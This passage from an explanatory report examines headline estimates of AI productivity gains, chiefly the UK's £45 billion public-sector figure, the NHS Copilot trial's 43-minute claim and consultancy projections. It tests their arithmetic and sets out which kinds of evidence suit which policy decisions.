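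American productivity has nevertheless been growing quickly. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a fund manager's note, reports that output per hour outside farming rose 2.9% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. That is 1.1 percentage points above the average since 2019, a gap that happens to match Anthropic's revised estimate almost exactly.

GSFM doubts that AI use is the main cause of the 2025 rise in output per hour. Output per hour rose because employment barely grew while GDP held up. Part of the GDP growth came from building data centres, which adds to output but needs few workers. Investment in AI can therefore raise a country's measured productivity before AI saves workers any time.

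A gain of 0.3 to 0.6 points a year, as the worker survey implies, would be hard to spot in these figures because productivity growth varies by more than that from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. Over a decade, though, such a gain is worth a great deal.

### Why a missing gain settles little

A forecast could be correct even if the statistics showed no improvement in the early years, because adoption starts slowly. Arnon projects that AI will add 0.01 percentage points to growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030. The OECD and Anthropic estimates are ten-year totals divided by ten, which hides this pattern. Filippucci and colleagues also mention the J-curve as a reason to expect modest gains at first.

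Statisticians also miss some improvements in quality. If a law firm uses AI to write clearer contracts for the same fee, its clients are better off, but measured output stays the same unless they adjust the price index. In parts of the public sector, statisticians assume that output grows as fast as inputs, so no gain from AI could appear in their figures.

Investment distorts measured productivity in both directions. A data centre counts as output when builders finish it, which raises labour productivity. It also counts as capital from then on, so total factor productivity can fall until customers make full use of it. Much of what other firms spend on AI never counts as investment. Suppose a firm of 100 people has five of them spend a year redesigning its procedures. Its sales may fall by 5% that year, and its accounts show lower productivity, even though the new procedures will pay off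 later.

None of this can explain a missing gain forever, and large estimates can be checked against the statistics sooner than small ones. If AI added 1.8 points a year, output per hour would be 9% higher after five years, which would be hard to overlook. On Arnon's projection, the total gain by 2030 would be well under 1%.

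## Checking the headline figures used in policy

The economists behind most national forecasts publish their formulas, so anyone can change an input and see what happens. Ministers and health services more often announce a single number in a press release, and its assumptions may be several documents away. Five questions help to show what such a number is worth:

1. Where did it first appear? People who copy a figure often leave out its conditions.
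2. What went into it? Look for the number of people, the minutes or share of tasks, and the price of an hour.
3. Who produced it, and do they gain if readers believe it?
4. Did somebody measure it, or does it describe what could happen under certain assumptions?
5. Do its parts agree? Add up the components, then divide the total by the number of people.

The last question needs only a calculator, and it catches a lot of errors.

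### The £45 billion a year for Britain's public sector

The best-known British figure comes from the *State of digital government review* (2025), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The review estimated that fully digital public services could bring over £45 billion a year in "unrealised savings and productivity benefits", or 4–7% of public sector spending. The estimate covers all digital technology, including online forms, not only AI. The title of the press release, *Archaic tech sees public sector miss £45 billion annual savings*, omits the productivity benefits.

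The review gave no breakdown. A minister gave one in an April 2025 written answer, which Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025) reproduces: £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud. These add up to £46 billion, which is consistent with "over £45 billion". Dunton's *Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says* (2025) reported the same answer but mistakenly gave the fraud figure as £10 billion, which would make the total £50 billion. Anyone who quoted the article instead of the answer would repeat the mistake.

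The £36 billion figure traces back to 2023 work by the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), then part of the Cabinet Office. According to the government's spending watchdog, the NAO (2024), the CDDO found that AI could automate the tasks it defined as routine, almost a third of the civil service total. The CDDO did not examine whether automating them was feasible or what it would cost.

Officials then scaled the result up to the whole public sector. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* describes a letter in which another minister explained the method to MPs. The original analysis covered central government, the NHS and the police. The £36 billion was the lower estimate and £72 billion the upper, with no date for achieving either.

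The range fits the review's percentages. If £45 billion is 4% of public spending, 7% is about £79 billion, and replacing £36 billion with £72 billion gives a total of £82 billion. The government used the lower figure, but that figure isn't cautious. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the chair said DSIT had told MPs that the method assumed 100% of routine tasks could be automated.

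A lot therefore depends on what "routine" means. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* reports figures that POLITICO got through freedom-of-information requests. Officials classed 62% of the work as routine for administrative assistants, 48% for executive officers and none for senior civil servants.

The staff who do the most routine work are also paid the least. Suppose a team has an administrative assistant on £24,000 and a senior official on £80,000. On average, 31% of their work is routine, but that routine work accounts for only 14% of their combined pay. The government had not published its method when the grade figures came out, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had allowed for these pay differences.

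A second estimate is similar to the first but only weakly confirms it, because both start from the same unpublished number. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, and Faculty, an AI company, put the potential saving from AI at £40 billion a year. According to Connected by Data's *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector* (2025), they appear to have taken a third of the £176 billion that the public sector was spending on staff, about £58 billion, and subtracted the cost of the technology. The one-third share came from the same 2023 analysis as the first estimate.

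### How much of it is cash?

Only part of the £45 billion would be cash-releasing. The minister who gave the breakdown expected a "sizable proportion" to be, but didn't say how much. The Government Digital Service's later *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026) estimates that AI could save the civil service £6.3 billion a year, with £1.1 billion in lower costs and £5.2 billion in productivity gains. That makes the cash share about 17%. If the same share applied to the £36 billion, roughly £6 billion of it would be cash.

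The guidance equates the £5.2 billion of productivity gains with 5.2 million working hours, which would make an hour worth £1,000. At £30 an hour, 5.2 million hours would be worth £156 million. The intended figure may have been 5.2 million hours a week, which over 45 weeks would give a believable £22 an hour, but that isn't in the text. A department that copied the hours into a business case could be wrong by a factor of more than 30.

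The guidance also puts the gain in the wider public sector at £23.7 billion: £13.6 billion in health, £7.5 billion in education and £2.6 billion in policing. Adding the civil service brings the total to £30 billion, £6 billion short of the earlier £36 billion. The gap might exist because the list omits councils and other bodies, or because the method changed.

To turn £36 billion of staff time into cash, the government would have to employ far fewer people. The Tony Blair Institute's *The potential impact of AI on the public sector workforce* puts the public sector wage bill at £240 billion for the equivalent of five million full-time staff, or £48,000 each. At that average, £36 billion would pay for 750,000 full-time posts. For comparison, the Department for Work and Pensions cut about 36,000 junior administrative jobs in 14 years, the most of any department, according to figures cited by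 Connected by Data.

Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, made a similar point to the committee in October 2025. Most public money goes on salaries and infrastructure, so cutting £45 billion would be very difficult without large reductions in one or the other. He thought improving services by that much within existing spending was more achievable. Departments' published efficiency plans added up to only £8 billion or £9 billion, which he called a much more reasonable figure, though he found the plans vague.

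Time savings are easiest to turn into cash where demand for a service is steady and staff already meet it, as with typing in data from paper forms. Where there is a backlog, Connected by Data expects managers to use the saved time to clear it. That can still save money if the state pays for people while they wait. For example, an elderly patient who is well enough to leave hospital may stay in a bed while waiting for a social care assessment. A faster assessment frees the bed as well as the assessor's time.

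Even a recorded fall in cost needs checking. The government's guidance reports that an AI system at Citizens Advice Scotland cut annual costs from £500,000 to under £30,000, and that advisers moved from the contact centre to frontline work. If the £500,000 included their pay, some of that cost moved to another budget instead of being saved.

### What MPs objected to and how the government replied

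In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) listed hype as one of four barriers to digital government and gave the £45 billion figure as its example. Three months earlier, the chair of another committee, which examines public spending, had questioned the saving of 26 minutes a day reported from the cross-government Copilot trial. His letter, the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026), asked how officials had calculated this "curiously specific" figure, how saved time would become a public benefit, and whether anyone had counted the costs of licences, training, maintenance and security.

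In a written answer of May 2026, the government defended the figure as "an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving" (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2026). In an answer a year earlier, also on Parallel Parliament, it said the figure was meant to show the "value at stake" and that any actual project would need its own appraisal of costs and benefits.

The Treasury seems to have treated it that way. It left the £45 billion out of the 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets, and described it in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) as a long-term estimate. Departments must instead find savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028–29. According to the IFS, an economic research institute, the plans include almost £14 billion of efficiency gains in delivering public services.

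This is a fair defence of the estimate, but ministers haven't always used it so carefully. In November 2025, the minister for digital government told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that there were potentially £45 billion of efficiency savings, that efficiency makes government cheaper, and that the money could then go back into public services. But a department can reinvest only those savings that release cash.

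Laura Gilbert, who used to run the government's AI incubator, told MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess", Computer Weekly reports. She said some of the gains would be quick and easy, but much of the rest would come from a long tail of projects that might each take a year and a half to save 1%, using people who could be doing something else. If she is right, the first few billion in savings could be well worth pursuing, even though the last few would cost more to achieve than they are worth.

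### The NHS and 43 minutes a day

In October 2025, the UK government's *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings* announced the results of a Copilot trial with more than 30,000 NHS workers. It said the assistant could save 43 minutes per person per day, and that a full rollout could save up to 400,000 hours a month. The release also mentioned savings of millions of pounds a month "based on 100,000 users". With 20 working days in a month, the figures compare as follows:

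| Calculation | Hours a month |
|---|---|
| Meeting notes, as published | 83,333 |
| Email summaries, as published | 271,000 |
| Other savings, as published | 13,200 |
| Sum of the three parts | 367,533 |
| Total, as published | up to 400,000 |
| 100,000 users × 43 minutes a day | 1,433,333 |
| 100,000 users × 12 minutes a day | 400,000 |

The two headline numbers can't describe the same people. If 100,000 users each saved 43 minutes a day, the total would be about 1.4 million hours, more than three times the published one. If the total is right, each user saves about 12 minutes. (The release attaches the 100,000 users to the money and not directly to the hours. If the hours cover more people than that, each of them saves even less.)

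The parts also suggest how the total was calculated. The NHS holds about a million online meetings a month, and 83,333 hours is exactly five minutes per meeting. The email figure is about 95 seconds for each of the 10.3 million emails that staff send. These look like assumed savings multiplied by the number of meetings and emails. That would make them a scenario, but the press release presents them as trial results.

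The release also equates 43 minutes a day with five weeks a year. That is right for someone who works 260 days a year, which means every weekday with no holidays. For someone who works 225 days, the saving is 4.3 weeks.

In June 2026, NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* announced plans to extend Copilot to 505,000 staff, with the rollout due to finish by October. It repeated the 43-minute figure and said the trial had shown that a full rollout could save "millions of hours of staff time per month". The claim follows from that figure, which would give 7.2 million hours a month across 505,000 people. But this is 18 times the monthly total that the government had drawn from the same trial eight months earlier.

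The origin of the 43-minute figure is less certain because the account of it is second-hand. Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”* says that the figure came from 86 case studies, which the participating organisations had nominated as successes, and that nobody had timed the work. It cites a freedom-of-information disclosure reported in the magazine Private Eye. Office Watch also says that the consultancy Accenture, which sells Copilot projects, wrote the evaluation, and that the same document contained figures of 33 minutes a day and four hours a month.

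Four hours a month is 12 minutes a working day, so this part of the account fits the arithmetic in the government's press release. Office Watch goes further and calls 12 minutes "the real number", partly because HMRC also found about 12. But HMRC's participants also estimated their own savings, and they do different work from NHS staff. The match is a reason to distrust the 43-minute figure, but it doesn't prove that NHS staff save 12 minutes.

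The rollout may still be good value. Office Watch puts the deal at around £120 million, or £238 per person. If that pays for only one year, half of the saved time becomes useful work, and that work is worth £24 an hour, each person has to save about 20 hours a year, a little over five minutes a day, to cover the licence. Including training and support would raise this break-even figure. The NHS could have made a believable case with a saving of 12 minutes a day, and it would have had less to explain if hospitals later failed to save the other 31 minutes.

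Other countries have produced both favourable and unfavourable figures. Office Watch describes a 14-week Copilot trial at Australia's Treasury in 2024, in which 218 staff rated the tool less useful than they had expected. The trial was small and the tool has changed since, but a survey that records expectations beforehand can show when a tool falls short of them. The favourable figures include the Bank of Korea's potential gain of 1.0%, which came from a scenario rather than a measurement.

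### Two projections taken apart

Consultancies and think tanks produce many of the largest figures. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which helps companies adopt AI, projects that AI could add between £400 billion and £1 trillion to British GDP. To its credit, BCG publishes its assumptions in its *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note*, which uses nearly the same growth accounting as the OECD.

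The £1 trillion figure is a ten-year total from the highest of three scenarios. It averages £100 billion a year, but the gains start small and grow. BCG notes that counting the full gain in every year would roughly double the total, so the gain in the last year is probably about £200 billion. Labour productivity rises by 0.8 percentage points a year in this scenario, compared with 0.3 in the lowest.

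Several choices push the result up:

- Adoption rises from 8% of firms to 76%. The 8% counts only firms that process data with machine learning, while about 35% use AI of some kind. BCG prefers the narrow measure because it better reflects AI that is built into a firm's operations. But it takes the path to 76% from the spread of the internet, which firms could adopt without changing much.
- All the time saved becomes output.
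- When a single source gives a range of gains, BCG uses the top of it. A study that found 10% to 30% would count as 30%.
- To get from total factor productivity to output per hour, BCG divides by a labour share of 0.57. The usual figure for the whole economy is 0.67.

The effect of three of these on the top scenario is easy to estimate:

| Change to BCG's assumptions | Ten-year total |
|---|---|
| None | £1,000 billion |
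| Labour share of 0.67 | £850 billion |
| Adoption starts at 35% | £600 billion |
| Half of the saved time becomes output | £500 billion |
| All three | £260 billion |

(The adoption row keeps the timing of the gains the same, which is a simplification.)

Other assumptions lower the estimate. BCG counts only what AI can do now, and where it has no good evidence for an industry, it assumes a gain of 15%, half of the OECD's 30%. A pass-through of 50% may also be too low over ten years. The £260 billion is therefore no better a forecast than the £1 trillion. BCG says that its model is not a GDP forecast, a caveat that is easy to omit when quoting the total.

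The Tony Blair Institute's 2024 paper *The economic case for reimagining the state* bases its own estimate on tasks instead of industries. The institute used an AI model to estimate which public sector tasks AI could help with and how much time it would save. The result was about a fifth of all staff time, equivalent to a million full-time posts. After costs, that would be worth £10 billion a year by the end of the current Parliament and £34 billion a year by the end of the next, provided that the government uses the saved time to reduce its workforce. Without that reduction, the government would not have the £34 billion to spend, although the public might get better services.

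Government analysts now use a similar technique. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025) had an AI model assess the tasks in adverts for 193,497 civil service vacancies. This covers far more jobs than any trial could, but adverts list duties without the hours they take. For example, an advert might list taking minutes, which AI can do entirely, and managing a caseload, which it can't do at all. Averaging the two tasks gives an exposure of 50%. But if the minutes take two hours of a 37.5-hour week, AI can do only about 5% of the job.

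Sometimes the first question is enough to rule a figure out. A summary of Mordechai and O'Brien (2026), in *The Agentic State*, credits the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, with an estimate that AI could unlock up to £41 billion a year in the public sector, but gives no reference. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports a different estimate from the forecaster, that AI might raise productivity growth by as much as 0.8 percentage points within ten years, with great uncertainty and most of the effect in the later years. Nobody should attribute the £41 billion to the forecaster unless it appears in one of the forecaster's own documents.

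### The Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing

In a May 2026 briefing, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, found the same kinds of weakness across many public sector studies. Markson (2026) summarises the briefing in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*. Most of the studies measure time or cost but not whether services improved. Many leave out the technology's lifetime costs, and companies that sell AI are involved in much of the research.

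Parker (2026) notes in *Measuring up* that some surveys don't let people answer that a task took longer with AI. Such a survey can't record lost time, so its average will be above zero even if gains and losses cancel out. Suppose half the staff gain ten minutes and half lose ten. If the second group has to answer "no time saved", the survey reports an average saving of five minutes.

The briefing also warns that weak methods are becoming standard because new tools make them easy to repeat. The Government Digital Service, for example, offers departments "plug and play" code that uses an AI model to score their job descriptions. Any errors the model makes would affect the estimates of every department that runs the code.

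The institute makes four recommendations. Researchers should publish ranges that include cases where AI makes no difference or does harm. They should track errors, service quality and fairness as well as time saved. They should use more than one method, checking people's own estimates against observed work and asking workers to review claims about automation. They should also say where a result applies, because the same tool can save time in one office and create work in another.

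If Office Watch's account of the NHS case is right, following the first recommendation would have put 12, 33 and 43 minutes in the same press release. The third recommendation helps only when the methods can go wrong in different ways, so a survey of users and a count of finished cases are useful together, but two models that both start from the same third of tasks are not.

### Why use projections at all?

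Trials also have serious limits. They usually test one tool with one group of staff, and the tool has often changed by the time the results arrive. A trial that adds an assistant to existing procedures can't show what would happen if a department redesigned the whole service. Anyone planning a five-year computer contract or deciding how many people to train has to make assumptions about the future, and a projection at least puts those assumptions in writing where others can challenge them.

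Projections can also be useful even when their totals are wrong. Suppose a projection puts the share of work that AI could do at 40% in a licensing office and 10% in an inspection team. If both figures are four times too high, the licensing office is still the better place for a pilot. The error would matter much more if a finance director used the projection to cut the licensing budget by 40%.

Waiting for better evidence has a cost, and it can be compared with the cost of being wrong. Suppose an AI system costs a council £5 million a year. A projection suggests that it will bring benefits of £12 million a year, but the council thinks there is only a 30% chance of that and a 70% chance of £1 million. A one-year pilot would cost £200,000 and settle the question. Over five years, the average results are:

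| Choice | Expected net gain |
|---|---|
| Sign a five-year contract now | −£3.5 million |
| Start everywhere now, and cancel after a year if it fails | £7.7 million |
| Run the pilot, then decide | £8.2 million |

The council shouldn't commit to five years based on the projection. But starting now with the right to cancel is nearly as good as waiting for the pilot, because the early benefits if the project succeeds would offset most of the money lost if it fails. If the chance of success were 40%, starting now would be better.

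This works only if the council can tell after a year whether the system has failed. Once everyone has the system, there is nobody left to compare its users with. Introducing it office by office in a random order would solve that, but would slow the start. Large rollouts such as the NHS one suit this approach because half a million people can't all start on the same day anyway.

### Which evidence for which decision

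The weight that evidence deserves depends on how much a mistake would cost and how easily somebody could reverse it.

| Evidence | Good enough for | Too weak for |
|---|---|---|
| AI model's scores of job adverts or task lists | Choosing where to run a pilot | Setting budgets or staff numbers |
| Users' own estimates of time saved | Finding out which tasks a tool might help with | Multiplying by headcount |
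| Randomised trial with timed or counted work | Buying a similar tool for similar staff | A national total |
| Output and spending records, with a comparison group | Changing budgets and staff numbers | Judging a very different tool |
| Scenarios for the whole economy | Planning for a range of possible futures | Promising tax cuts or extra spending |

A projection can be more useful than a randomised trial. If a department wants to know whether a new agent could handle an entire application process, a trial of an email assistant from 2024 provides very little evidence, and a careful estimate based on the steps of that process may be more useful. The department should then run a small test with real applications and replace each assumption in the estimate with a measurement as results come in.

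Staff cuts need the strongest evidence because they are hard to undo. A department that cancels an unsuccessful licence loses a year's fee, but if it lets experienced caseworkers go because of a projection, it may spend years recruiting and training replacements while the people whose cases they handled wait longer. It would be safer to introduce the tool first, count finished cases and later corrections long enough to see a steady gain, and then reduce posts as people leave.
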